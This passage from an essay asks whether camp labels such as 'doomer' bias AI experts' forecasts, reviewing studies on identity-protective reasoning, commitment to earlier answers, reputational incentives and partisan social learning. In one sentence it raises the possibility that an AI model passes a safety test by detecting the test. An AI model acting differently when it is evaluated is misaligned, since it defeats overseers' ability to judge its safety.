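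Yu and Opfer found nearly the reverse with 1,000 Americans recruited online. Numeracy magnified the effect of prior belief but not that of political identity. More numerate participants did relatively better when the correct answer agreed with their prior beliefs, even for the skin cream, which is not a partisan topic. Yu and Opfer concluded that people were protecting their prior beliefs rather than their political side.

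That conclusion needs some caution because Yu and Opfer hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and overall their participants got 49.9% of the first problems right, about what guessing would produce. Politics was also only weakly related to opinions about gun control in this sample (a correlation of 0.24), so the study was unlikely to detect an effect of political identity. Still, the skin-cream result is what one would expect if surprise is enough to make people recheck.

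Bonomi's *Disagreement Spillovers* (2026) examines trust through survey experiments on about 6,500 American adults. In the main experiment, people read an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, either alone or with a statement by the same source for or against abortion rights. The case for the agreement was less persuasive to people who disagreed with the source about abortion. Their support for the agreement was about 13 percentage points lower than that of people who had read the case alone, and was also lower than that of people who had read nothing. Agreeing with the source about abortion made no clear difference.

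Bonomi argues that if people simply took a shared view on abortion as a sign of good judgment, they would believe an ally more as well as an opponent less. Only disagreement had an effect, so Bonomi thinks people were distancing themselves from someone they saw as an outsider. The effect also disappeared when the two statements came from different sources, so merely thinking about abortion didn't cause it.

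The asymmetry is suggestive, but a more complicated explanation based on trust could still account for it. Someone who assumes that strangers are reasonable until proven otherwise learns little when a stranger agrees with them and a lot when the stranger disagrees. The finding matters for AI camps because an optimist who learns that a speaker is a doomer may also discount what the speaker says about chip production, whether from distrust, dislike or both.

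Experimenters have also tried hiding party logos and paying for correct answers. Both target the motive more directly than adjusting for prior beliefs does.

### Seven researchers who disagreed about rigidity

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more rigid than other political groups, all groups are equally rigid, or the extremes on both sides are the most rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested all three views in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, so that nobody can choose a method that favours their own side.

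The team listed 44 measures of rigidity from earlier research but could agree on only one, which was how far people change their minds when they see evidence. They then tested political statements and sources on 2,012 people to find statements that formed balanced pairs and sources, such as universities, that left and right trusted about equally. This removed much of the problem of unequal priors and trust in advance.

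In the two main studies, a total of 6,181 participants rated the accuracy of statements from 0 to 100, read some evidence in favour and rated them again. One participant might see the claim that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and another the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. For the second study, the team recruited extra people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative.

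Depending on the topic, between 54% and 68% of people moved towards the evidence. On average, liberals moved 20.4 points and conservatives 17.7 in the first study, and 14.7 and 12.8 in the second. People with more extreme politics also moved less, but in the combined data each standard deviation of extremity reduced movement by only 1.0 to 1.5 points. The researchers agreed on all these numbers but thought that supporters of rival theories could each cite them as support. They recommended asking when politics makes people rigid rather than who is more rigid.

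These studies don't directly test Kahan's theory, because comparing liberals with conservatives will show no difference if both protect their identities equally, however strongly they do so. The results on extremity are more relevant, because people with more extreme politics are presumably more attached to their side. Extremity reduced belief change by a little under a tenth of the average change. If committed members of AI camps resisted evidence to the same degree, a report that should move them by 1.0 in log odds would move them by about 0.9.

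People who labeled themselves more conservative changed their minds slightly less, while conservative feelings about a list of political issues did not predict smaller changes. One would expect this if identifying with a side matters more than holding its opinions. But the effects are tiny, and the study wasn't designed to compare self-labels with opinions.

The researchers expected stronger effects on issues especially sensitive for a particular group. Extinction risk is such an issue for people who work on AI safety, so the effect on them may be larger than the small average effect in this study.

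### From American voters to AI experts

All of this research studied members of the public, and most of it concerned American party politics. AI experts differ from these participants in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect.

Being wrong about gun control has little effect on an ordinary voter, but an AI researcher who misjudges the technology may waste years on the wrong project, and an adviser's mistake may end up in a law. These consequences should encourage experts to be accurate, though much less on forecasts for 2100, where being wrong affects an expert almost as little as it affects a voter.

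Dissent may harm an expert more than it harms a voter. Kahan and colleagues list lost economic opportunities among the worst consequences a citizen can face for breaking with the group, and this is a more immediate worry for an expert whose employer, funders and co-authors all belong to one camp. But the experiments above didn't measure such harms among AI experts, and if experts are like the partisans in the research that Hyland and Albarracin cite, they overestimate how much they would be punished.

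AI camps are also much newer than American parties. Many people grow up as Democrats or Republicans, while "doomer" only became a common word for a view about AI in the last few years. Kahan's theory applies when a belief has come to signal membership in a group, and most AI researchers' beliefs about AI probably don't do that yet. Most respondents in the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, which people with a side to defend don't do. The theory fits a few hundred prominent people with public positions much better than it fits the thousands who answer surveys.

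For those prominent people, belief and group membership are unusually closely linked, so they have more to lose by changing their minds. A Republican who comes to support gun control is still a Republican, because the party stands for many other things, but a doomer who comes to think the risk is 1% is no longer a doomer.

The effect of expertise is harder to determine. Being good at nine word problems is very different from knowing how AI systems work, and most AI researchers would probably get all nine right. Experts know more counterarguments, which could help them dismiss unwelcome results. They also have better-founded prior beliefs, so they are more often right to dismiss a surprising result. When an expert rejects a paper, it would be hard for an observer to tell which of these explains the rejection.

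The evidence about AI is also far more ambiguous than Kahan's table, which had a correct answer. When a model behaves well in a safety test, one expert may conclude that it is safe and another that it detected the test. This ambiguity makes it easier for loyalty to sway experts' judgments, but it also makes honest disagreement more likely. Either could explain why months of argument changed few forecasts in the 2022 tournament.

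Kahan's design could be used on AI experts with little change. An experimenter could show optimists and pessimists the same results, labelled for some as a test of an AI safety method and for others as a test of a fertiliser. The results would have to be harder to interpret than a comparison of 75% with 84%. If the camps agreed about the fertiliser but disagreed about the safety method, even after the experimenter accounted for their prior beliefs, that would be much better evidence of identity-protective cognition among AI experts than any study of voters.

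## Self-image, consistency and reputation

Even without identity-protective cognition, a label could shift the forecast of an expert who reads every paper on AI fairly. Someone who thinks of themselves as a doomer may settle on the number a doomer would give. Someone who said 30% on a podcast last year may be reluctant to say 10% now, and a commentator whose audience comes for alarming predictions has a reason to keep making them.

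### Nouns and voters

Describing someone with a noun ("a doomer") seems to suggest something deeper about the person than describing the same outlook with a verb phrase ("expects AI to end badly"). "Coffee-drinker" makes a taste for coffee sound more like part of someone's nature than "drinks a lot of coffee" does. Foroni and Rothbart (2011) report that Gregory Walton and Mahzarin Banaji found this kind of effect among college students in 2004, including when the students generated the descriptions themselves.

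Foroni and Rothbart also suggest that nouns may bring to mind a category's extreme examples rather than its average member. If so, "doomer" makes people think of someone like Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.9%, and not of a researcher whose estimate is 15%. Public images that extreme would let labels widen the gap between camps.

If a noun makes a trait seem permanent, people who accept the noun might start to behave in line with it. In 2011, Walton, Christopher Bryan and two colleagues published two experiments that tested this on American voters. Just before an election, people answered ten online questions, worded either about being "a voter" or about "voting". Turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among those who got the "voter" wording, in California in 2008 and in New Jersey in 2009. This was a surprisingly large effect for a change of a few words, and if it were right,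 being called a "doomer" or an "optimist" might strongly affect people's behavior too.

Other researchers couldn't reproduce it. *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* reports a much larger experiment during the 2014 primary elections in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee, where the noun made no difference. Three of the original researchers replied that those elections were too dull, and that being a voter matters to people only when an election is close and widely discussed.

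Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, answered this objection with an experiment on 2,219 registered voters in seven states, run the day before the 2016 presidential election. Turnout was 75.9% among people who got the noun, 78.5% among those who got the verb and 77.8% among those who answered questions about shopping. The noun group's turnout was thus 2.6 points lower than the verb group's, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way, based on the standard error implied by the published figures. An effect of 11 points is far outside that range. In Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania, where the race was close, the noun group was 0.8 points ahead, which could easily be chance.

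Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien argued in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (2019) that researchers who repeat an experiment have so many choices about its design and analysis that they can easily miss a real effect. They reanalysed data from an earlier replication and found a significant effect of the noun. A critic replied in Replication Index's *Christopher J. Bryan claims replicators p-hack to get non-significant results* (2019) that Bryan's original results came from p-hacking, meaning trying analyses until one gives the desired answer. The 2016 experiment by Gerber and colleagues is the best guide here because they committed to a design and an analysis in advance.

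Writing "doomers" instead of "people who expect disaster" in a questionnaire is therefore unlikely to change anyone's forecast much. But these experiments exposed people for only a few minutes to a word that most Americans would happily accept. Someone who has introduced themselves as a doomer for five years has had much longer to build a self-image around the word.

Experts' self-image could plausibly affect their forecasts. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, point out that people remember what they did better than why they did it. They may therefore infer what kind of person they are from their past actions, much as a stranger would. An expert who remembers giving ten gloomy interviews, but only vaguely remembers the evidence behind them, could conclude "I'm a pessimist about this" and answer the next question accordingly.

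### Peas in a bowl

Falk and Zimmermann, economists at the University of Bonn, also tested what happens after people commit to a number. They showed 54 students a bowl of 3,000 peas and paid them up to €10 for a good estimate of the number of peas. About half of the students wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded. All the students then learned that an earlier group had guessed 2,615 on average, and that such averages are often close to the truth. The students who had already written an estimate could revise it, while the others gave their first.

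Only 5 of the 28 students who wrote down an early estimate had come closer to the truth than the hint of 2,615 peas. Yet just 28% of those students ended up within 300 peas of the hint, compared with 54% of the students who hadn't written one down. Their final estimates were also further from the truth, by 512 peas on average. The samples are small, but the students lost money by sticking to their guesses, even though they didn't belong to opposing camps and had no prior opinion about the number of peas.

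Even an offhand answer can have this effect. In another of Falk and Zimmermann's experiments, half of the 64 students answered a question in a long survey about how much of €15 they would hypothetically give to charity. Their average answer was €4.27. When the experimenters later gave everyone a real €15, these students donated €5.38 on average, while the others donated €7.63. About two thirds of those who had answered the question gave exactly the amount they had stated. An AI researcher who makes up a P(doom) on the spot for a podcast host may similarly stick to that number afterwards.

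Falk and Zimmermann distinguish this from anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards an unrelated number, such as the result of a wheel of fortune. Here the estimate moves towards the person's own number. This matters for labels because experts are drawn towards what they said before rather than towards the position of their camp.

The wish to be consistent with earlier forecasts delays an expert's revision, but the delay fades if the expert keeps giving numbers. Suppose an expert said 1% in 2023 and now believes 10%, and each new statement is a compromise in log odds, with invented weights of 0.7 on the current belief and 0.3 on the previous statement. If the belief stays at 10%, the expert will say 5.1% this year, 8.2% next year and 9.4% the year after. A camp's influence may not fade, because people will still expect the same views from skeptics after one of them has changed their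 mind.

### Who saw the first answer

An expert may have made their first forecast publicly, such as on YouTube, or in a private notebook, and it would be useful to know how much this matters. The classic experiment is described in Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, from the 1950s. They asked 101 New York students which of three lines was as long as a given line. The task was easy, but in 24 of the 36 rounds the students first heard or saw what seemed to be three other participants give the same wrong answer. These were the experimenters' accomplices or, in some versions, lights on a panel that an accomplice controlled.

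Some students wrote down their own judgment before learning what the others thought. The table gives the average number of times students went along with a wrong answer.

| What the student did first | Behind a partition | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it after each round | 3.90 | – |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
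| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 | 2.52 |

The erasable pad shows the effect of a private commitment, since the students knew that nobody else would see their answers. It prevented about two errors per student, a little under half as many as the signed sheet. The rest of the signed sheet's effect seems to come from other people being able to see the answer. The unsigned sheet complicates this explanation, because it worked as well as the signed one even though nobody collected it. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that writing in ink on a sheet that stayed on the desk felt public. Each row of the table has only 11 to 13 students per column, so the proportions are rough.

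Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, again found that writing down a first estimate makes people's final beliefs less accurate. In 2011 they had stressed the wish to look strong to others, but now concluded that an internal desire to act consistently explains the results well. If they are right, even a forecaster on an anonymous panel could stick to last year's number.

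Commitment made people less accurate about the peas, where they resisted a helpful hint, and more accurate about the lines, where they resisted accomplices who gave wrong answers. Because commitment holds people to their first answer, whatever it was, it can also protect an expert from a label's influence. A researcher who wrote down 5% before learning that everyone else at the safety institute says 20% should be harder to pull towards 20% than one who had never settled on a number.

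Deutsch and Gerard also found that even a group created for an experiment can increase conformity. They told 15 of the students that they were members of a group, and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win tickets to a Broadway play. Although the prize rewarded accuracy and the students sat behind partitions, they went along with the wrong answer 12.47 times on average, more than twice as often as students who weren't given these instructions. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. AI experts who share an office, a funder and a cause presumably feel more obligation to each other than these students did, but they also have much more evidence to rely on than someone who has seen some lines for a few seconds.

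### A reason to stand out

Public forecasts can also affect experts' careers. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts*, note that firms employ economic forecasters partly for publicity. A bank whose economist correctly predicts a recession gets into the newspapers, but it gets much less attention if forty other economists predicted it too. In their model, forecasters' pay depends on both accuracy and publicity, so economists with identical beliefs publish different forecasts, and the distribution of those forecasts resembles the true probabilities of the outcomes.

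An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten commentators all believe there is a 30% chance that AI will do most office work by 2030. Each has to predict publicly that it will or that it won't, and in 2030 those who were right evenly split $100,000 in book deals and speaking fees.

If all ten say it won't, each can expect 0.7 × $100,000 / 10, or $7,000. A commentator who switches to saying it will can expect 0.3 × $100,000, or $30,000, because nobody else would share it. Others will follow until three say it will and seven say it won't. At that point everyone can expect $10,000 and nobody gains by switching, because a fourth believer could expect only $7,500 and an eighth skeptic only $8,750.

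All ten commentators hold exactly the same belief, but a journalist would now report that the field is split between three believers and seven skeptics. The two camps differ only in what their members say, and that difference lasts for years.

Laster and colleagues found evidence among actual forecasters for their model's prediction that those whose wages depend most on publicity differ most from the consensus. In a 1997 version of their paper, they note that the consensus beats almost every individual forecaster, yet many regularly depart from it substantially. Forecasters who only wanted to be accurate would stay closer to it.

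Applied to AI, the model implies that people who earn their living from books, talks and subscriptions should give more extreme forecasts than academics who answer surveys. They may well do so. But podcast hosts also prefer guests with striking views, another selection effect that would produce the same pattern even if every guest were sincere. Ruling it out would require knowing what the guests said before they were famous.

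### A reason to blend in

The wish for a good reputation can also make forecasters more conventional. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model a forecaster who has some private information and wants the market to think it is good. An honest forecast is a weighted average:

honest forecast = [τ / (τ + ν)] × private evidence + [ν / (τ + ν)] × what everyone already expected

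Here τ is the precision of the private evidence and ν is the precision of the common expectation, so the more precise one gets more weight. Suppose everyone expects AGI in 2040, an AI researcher's private evidence points to 2030, and the two are equally precise. The researcher's honest forecast is then 2035.

The audience will eventually learn when AGI arrived, and will judge the researcher by how close the private evidence came. The researcher's best guess is 2035, so the researcher benefits if the audience believes the evidence pointed to 2035, when it actually pointed to 2030. An audience that assumes forecasts are honest will believe this if the researcher says 2037 or 2038, halfway between 2035 and the conventional 2040. The researcher therefore looks better informed by moving towards the conventional view.

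Audiences can also work this out. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the bias then disappears, but forecasters still don't forecast honestly. Their wish to look like good forecasters makes their forecasts less precise than they could be.

In a contest that only one person can win, forecasters instead put more weight on their private evidence than an honest forecast would, because a correct forecast far from the conventional view has fewer rivals. The researcher in the example might say 2033. Much the same happens to the ten commentators.

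Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that all forecasters face the same market with the same expectations, but prominent AI experts often have audiences that expect different things. A skeptic's readers may expect AGI in 2070, and a doomer's in 2030. If each expert shades their forecast towards what their own audience expects, the same wish to look well informed moves the two forecasts further apart. This extension is speculative, but it would explain why the weight w in a model of labels might be greater than zero even for experts who are good at judging evidence.

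In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputational model in a laboratory and partly confirmed it. As the theory implies, participants were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when the people judging them expected the truth. But the experiment also produced two results that the standard theory doesn't predict. The finding about uncertainty is mildly reassuring for AI forecasts, because the outcomes they concern are among the most uncertain.

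Records of real economic forecasts are more consistent with forecasters competing to get noticed than with forecasters trying to blend in. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which high forecasts tend to turn out too high and low forecasts too low, so forecasters seem to exaggerate. But they may not be doing so deliberately. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual professional forecasters typically overreact to their own news, and attribute this to how people form beliefs. Such honest overreaction would produce the same forecasts as exaggerating to get noticed.

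### A reason to stay in character

In all these models, the audience finds out who was right. It can't do that for a forecast about 2100, so it has to judge forecasters by something else it can observe, such as whether they keep saying the same thing.

An experiment in Falk and Zimmermann's 2011 paper, later published in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), comes close to this situation. Students looked at two texts for a minute each and estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in each. Both texts contained it 233 times, and everyone knew the counts were equal. Other students then had to hire one of two estimators for a further task. They saw how far apart each estimator's two answers were, but not how accurate the answers were. Three quarters hired the more consistent estimator.

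The estimators anticipated this. When they knew that someone would be choosing between them, their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 when nobody was choosing. The more consistent students were also more accurate when nobody was judging them, but there was no clear relationship among those competing to be hired. An audience that admires an AI expert for having said 20% since 2015 may be making the same mistake as the students who did the hiring, who treated consistency as a sign of accuracy.

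Financial markets reward consistency too. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* (Hilary and Hsu, 2013) found that analysts whose errors in predicting companies' earnings were consistent moved share prices more, were less likely to lose rank and were more likely to win "All Star" status. Consistency affected prices more than accuracy did, and analysts deliberately gave forecasts that were too low in order to be more consistent. Investors can correct a consistent error, for example by adding five cents to the forecasts of an analyst who is always five cents too low. Readers of AI forecasts may make a similar correction when they discount whatever a known doomer says, but they can't know how much to discount until some of the forecasts have come due.

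Some economic forecasters seem to lean the same way year after year. Weil's (2015) article in Institutional Investor, *For the Federal Reserve, the Economic Glass Is Half Full*, reports that officials at the US central bank tend to be too optimistic about the economy compared with private economists, and raises the possibility of an institutional bias. Another explanation is that productivity grew less than the Fed and others had expected, which would make a whole run of forecasts too high even if no one leaned towards optimism. Alex Pollock, a former head of the Federal Home Loan Bank of Chicago, suggested to the magazine that everyone's economic forecasts may be bad and the Fed's no different.

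Forecasters may also lean in one direction because they think some mistakes are worse than others. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* shows that the usual tests can't distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who would rather err in one direction. This seriously complicates the study of AI forecasts, because many people who work on AI safety think it is much worse to underestimate the danger than to overestimate it. Someone with that view might round 7% up to 10% every time. They would seem to be living up to the label "pessimist", but they would be rounding up because of a view about which mistakes are worse, which they might have held before anyone labeled them.

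The apparent bias may also not be real. Eva and Winkler, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, argue that forecast errors count as predictable only if somebody could have predicted them in advance. Most of the biases they examined did poorly on this test, although a persistent bias in interest-rate forecasts held up. Nobody can run this test on forecasts for 2100, so a person who has seemed too gloomy about AI for ten years might be right.

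### Changing position in public

If experts benefit from being consistent, they should lose something by changing their minds in public. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, recently made such a change. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. As late as 2026, he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at least most of a decade away. In a November 2026 essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

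Patel's earlier statements were very public, but that didn't prevent the revision. The theory of consistency can explain this. Falk and Zimmermann note that sticking to a position looks strong only while circumstances stay the same. Once they have clearly changed, it looks rigid or stupid, so people who change their minds will take trouble to point out what has changed. Patel did this by giving AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. Anyone who followed the news could see that progress, which made the revision easy to defend.

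Changing one's mind can improve a reputation. Li (2003) models an expert who reports to an employer twice as more information comes in. If able people learn faster than average ones, a reversal can be a sign of ability. In the model, average experts are more likely to defend their first report to seem consistent, even though consistency may then suggest that they are not very good. A commentator who reverses early, with good reasons, may gain more in reputation than one who holds out.

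Patel seems to have begun reasoning this way well before the announcement. The description of a June 2026 episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), already presents mathematics as a concrete picture of what AI progress in other fields will look like. The announcement came more than four months later. Reluctance to contradict earlier statements could explain the delay, but so could waiting to see whether the progress continued, and Patel's public record is consistent with either explanation.

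Patel was also less firmly labelled than many people in the debate, so a change of mind would not seem out of character. When Patel appeared on the interview show Triggernometry, the hosts divided their previous guests on AI into "evangelicals", "doomsday thinkers" and everyone in between. They presented Patel as someone who had explored the arguments in public, and wondered whether Patel had become more or less optimistic over time. An audience with that question in mind wants to hear about changes of view. The same is true of the mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt* introduces as "sometimes skeptical and sometimes enthusiastic" about AI in mathematics.

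A much harder test would be a well-known doomer who came to believe the risk was 2%, or a well-known skeptic who came to believe it was 30%. Each would disappoint an audience, contradict years of interviews and give up a description of themselves. Looking only at people who have announced such a change would be misleading, because it would miss those who changed their minds and kept quiet.

Researchers could learn more by comparing what the same experts say in public and in confidence. If a well-known pessimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% on podcasts and 15% in an anonymous survey taken the same week, reputation is the likely reason. If the expert says 40% both times, reputation probably has little effect, but self-image and memory of earlier answers could still be influencing both forecasts.

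## Experiments that show or hide group labels

An experiment could test the labels' effect by giving everyone the same information and randomly showing or hiding the group labels. Comparing what experts say in public and in confidence would show whether an audience matters, but it couldn't isolate their effect, because a podcast differs from an anonymous survey in many other ways. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI experts. The closest experiments asked American liberals and conservatives to judge factual questions, and the most famous one asked for a forecast.

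### First answers and later learning

A label could shift the first answer a person gives, or it could make the person learn less from other people afterwards. In log odds, the two effects look like this:

logit(final forecast) = logit(first answer without the label) + b + (1 − d) × evidence from others

Here b is the shift in the first answer, and d is the share of the evidence that the person ignores because of the label. Suppose an optimist would say 5% without any label, and each conversation with a well-informed colleague supplies evidence that should raise the forecast by 1.0 in log odds. With invented values for b and d, the forecasts are:

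| | First answer | After one conversation | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label effect | 5% | 12.5% | 89% |
| Label shifts the first answer (b = −0.2) | 4.1% | 10.5% | 86% |
| Label halves learning (d = 0.5) | 5% | 8.0% | 39% |

The lost learning doesn't show in the first answer, but after five conversations it matters far more than the shift. To tell the two effects apart, an experimenter has to collect answers before and after people hear from each other.

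### Forecasting Arctic sea ice

Arctic sea ice shrank to a record low in 2012. It covered more area in 2013, but that was still the sixth-lowest year on record. A NASA graph of the data showed a decades-long decline with an uptick at the end. Some news outlets reported a 60% increase in ice, as Akpan (2018) recounts in *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts*.

In *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (2018), Guilbeault, Becker and Centola showed this graph to 1,200 liberals and 1,200 conservatives and asked how much ice there would be in 2025. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants earned more, up to $2.50, the closer their answers came to the 4.04 million square kilometres in NASA's projections. Participants first answered alone and then had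 two chances to revise, with a minute for each answer.

The researchers put people into groups of 40, under four conditions:

- **Alone:** 12 groups of liberals and 12 of conservatives revised without seeing anyone else's answer.
- **No labels:** in 12 mixed networks, half liberal and half conservative, each person saw the average answer of four others.
- **Party logos:** 12 mixed networks saw the same kind of average with the Democratic donkey and the Republican elephant below it.
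- **Ideologies:** 12 mixed networks saw the average along with the four people's usernames and whether each was liberal or conservative.

People saw the logos and ideologies only when they revised their answers, so the experiment tests whether labels interfere with learning. It can't show whether labels change people's first answers.

The main measure was whether people correctly forecast less ice than at the last point on the graph. About 61% of conservatives and 74% of liberals did so at first. In the networks without labels, 88% of conservatives and 86% of liberals did so by the end, according to Sloane in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* Among people who revised alone, conservatives improved by only 3 points and liberals by only 5.

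The partisan gap remained in the networks with labels. Inverse's *Misinterpretation of Climate Data Comes Down to Political Loyalty* quotes the researchers as writing that with the logos on screen "social learning was prevented". Damon Centola, the senior researcher, told Sloane that the improvements "vanished completely with the mere suggestion of political party". If party logos can have this effect, writing "doomer" beside a forecaster's name could do serious harm.

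### Direction and distance

Measuring how far people's forecasts were from NASA's figure gives quite different results. The table shows the average fall in error between the first and last answers, in millions of square kilometres.

| Condition | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| No labels | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Ideologies | 0.57 | 0.58 |

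By this measure, conservatives improved by almost the same amount with and without labels. Liberals improved more with labels, although one unlabelled group whose error rose sharply lowered their unlabelled average to 0.26. The median for liberals in unlabelled networks was 0.35, still below both labelled averages.

The two measures can disagree because direction is scored with a cut-off, like the ones that sort experts into camps. If someone lowers a very high forecast most of the way to the graph's last point but stops above it, they are scored as not having learned on the direction measure.

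Guilbeault, Becker and Centola do report some evidence on how far forecasts moved that favours their conclusion. Among conservatives who initially got the direction wrong, those in unlabelled networks lowered their forecasts by 0.45 million square kilometres more than those who worked alone. Their counterparts in networks that showed logos or ideologies did not differ significantly from those who worked alone.

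But these tests compare each kind of network with people working alone, and testing the effect of labels requires comparing labelled with unlabelled networks. For the fall in conservatives' error, the P-value was 0.05 without labels and 0.12 with either kind of label. (A P-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the condition had no effect.) These P-values don't show that labels made a difference, especially since the average improvements were 0.57, 0.56 and 0.57.

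The researchers also ran the three kinds of network in separate periods over about a year. Within each period they randomly assigned people either to a network or to work alone, but they never randomly assigned people between labelled and unlabelled networks. First answers were similar across the conditions, which is reassuring, but randomly assigning the kind of network would have been better.

### Four scripted answers

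The researchers assigned labels directly in a smaller follow-up with 677 people. Each participant saw four scripted answers that seemed to come from other players. Two were far above the last point on the graph, and two were equally far below it. A random half of the participants also saw the word "conservative" next to the two high answers and "liberal" next to the two low ones. Everyone saw the same numbers in the same order, so only the labels differed.

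This study is the closest anyone has come to the experiment we would want to run on AI experts, but its results are weak. Without labels, significantly more conservatives switched from the wrong direction to the right one than the reverse (P = 0.02), but with labels the change wasn't significant (P = 0.21). Liberals improved significantly with or without labels.

Again, the useful comparison is between the two groups of conservatives, which were about the same size (149 and 140 people). Their P-values of 0.02 and 0.21 correspond to effects of about 2.3 and 1.25 standard errors. If the two results were equally noisy, the difference between them has a standard error √2 times as large, so it comes to (2.3 − 1.25)/1.41, or about 0.75 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about 45% of the time. The labels may have reduced learning among conservatives, but this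 follow-up is compatible with no effect.

### The sea-ice study fails to replicate

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 experiments from the journal that published the sea-ice study. Like the original researchers, they recruited participants from Mechanical Turk, but usually in much larger numbers. They aimed for a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original.

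Holzmeister and colleagues tried to replicate the sea-ice study with 2,001 people in 56 networks, 28 for each of two treatments. The original comparisons had 12 groups on each side. The new networks were slightly smaller than planned, with a median of 37 people compared with 40 in the original, which is unlikely to matter much. The replication failed, according to FORRT's *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends*, the study's entry in an atlas of replications.

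A replication counted as failed if it produced no statistically significant effect in the original direction. A failure doesn't prove that the true effect is zero. Holzmeister and colleagues also retested only one central result from each paper, so a study's other findings could still hold. Of the 26 experiments, 14 replicated. The other 12 mostly fell far short, with new effects averaging only about 3% of the original ones.

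Journalists covered the 2018 result widely. In Akpan's article, a communication researcher advised them to stop writing "Republicans say this and Democrats say that". That may be good advice for other reasons, but the sea-ice study is now poor evidence for it. The study is equally poor evidence that the word "doomer" stops AI experts from learning from each other.

### Groups from one side only

Many AI experts mostly discuss the risks with people who share their outlook. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola tested a similar setting with five all-liberal and five all-conservative networks, without group labels. By the end, 71% of conservatives in the all-conservative networks gave the right direction, compared with 88% in mixed networks. Liberals did about equally well in both kinds of network.

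The lack of significant improvement among the five conservative networks is only weak evidence that they did not improve. Even if all five had improved, an exact two-sided test based only on the ranks of the changes would have given a P-value of 0.06. Their 17-point deficit against mixed networks is harder to dismiss (P = 0.02).

In experiments reported in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) found that seeing other people's answers made beliefs more accurate and reduced polarisation, even in one-party groups. Theories of polarisation imply that people who talk only to their own side become more extreme and less accurate.

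A group whose members all lean one way can still disagree in ways that improve its average forecast. Whether the average improves depends more on who changes their forecast than on whether everyone belongs to the same camp. Suppose five pessimists privately put the chance of some AI accident next year at 10%, 12%, 15%, 30% and 60%, and well-informed outsiders would say 8%. If the two highest forecasters are the least confident and move furthest towards their colleagues, the group's average falls towards 8% without anyone meeting an optimist. If the two highest are the most confident and the others follow them, the average rises.

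Becker cautions in *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (GW School of Media and Public Affairs) that the participants had a reason to be accurate, and that a group wanting to stir up controversy might behave differently. Doomers and accelerationists arguing online often resemble such a group.

### Probabilities or verdicts

Camp labels also affect what people tell each other. An expert who says "I'm a pessimist" rather than "12%" gives colleagues something like a yes-or-no answer instead of a number they can compare with their own.

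*Probabilistic Social Learning Improves the Public's Detection of Misinformation* (Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker, 2020) compared two ways of sharing judgments among 900 people. Groups of 20 judged news items, half of them true, on subjects such as vaccines and terrorism. In 15 groups, people said whether each item was true, then saw what percentage of their group had said yes. In the other 30, they gave the probability that each item was true, then saw their group's average. Everyone could revise their answers twice, and nobody saw anyone else's politics.

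People who exchanged probabilities had 7.75 times the odds of revising in the right direction compared with people limited to yes or no, after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the news item. That figure overstates the advantage of probabilities, because someone who lowers the probability that a false story is true from 70% to 60% counts as improving, while someone limited to yes or no has to reverse their answer. A fairer comparison counts a probability as correct only if it falls on the right side of 50%. By that standard, people who started out wrong still improved more when they exchanged probabilities, though the result was borderline for individuals (P = 0.05) and clearer for the groups' collective judgments.

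Republicans were more inclined than Democrats to believe the items, and exchanging probabilities also seems to have narrowed this gap. *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, the published version of the study, reports that the gap in the yes-or-no groups was 13.5 percentage points before people saw each other's answers and about 14 afterwards. In the probability groups, it fell from 7 points to about 2, which was no longer statistically significant. But those groups started with a gap only about half as large, so the experiment doesn't show that exchanging probabilities would have closed a 13.5-point gap.

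An optimist who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 4% and hears that three colleagues are "concerned" may assume they think disaster is likely. If the optimist hears 11%, 12% and 15% instead, the disagreement looks small enough to discuss. Moving to 6% would then be a sensible response, but the label "optimist" wouldn't show the change.

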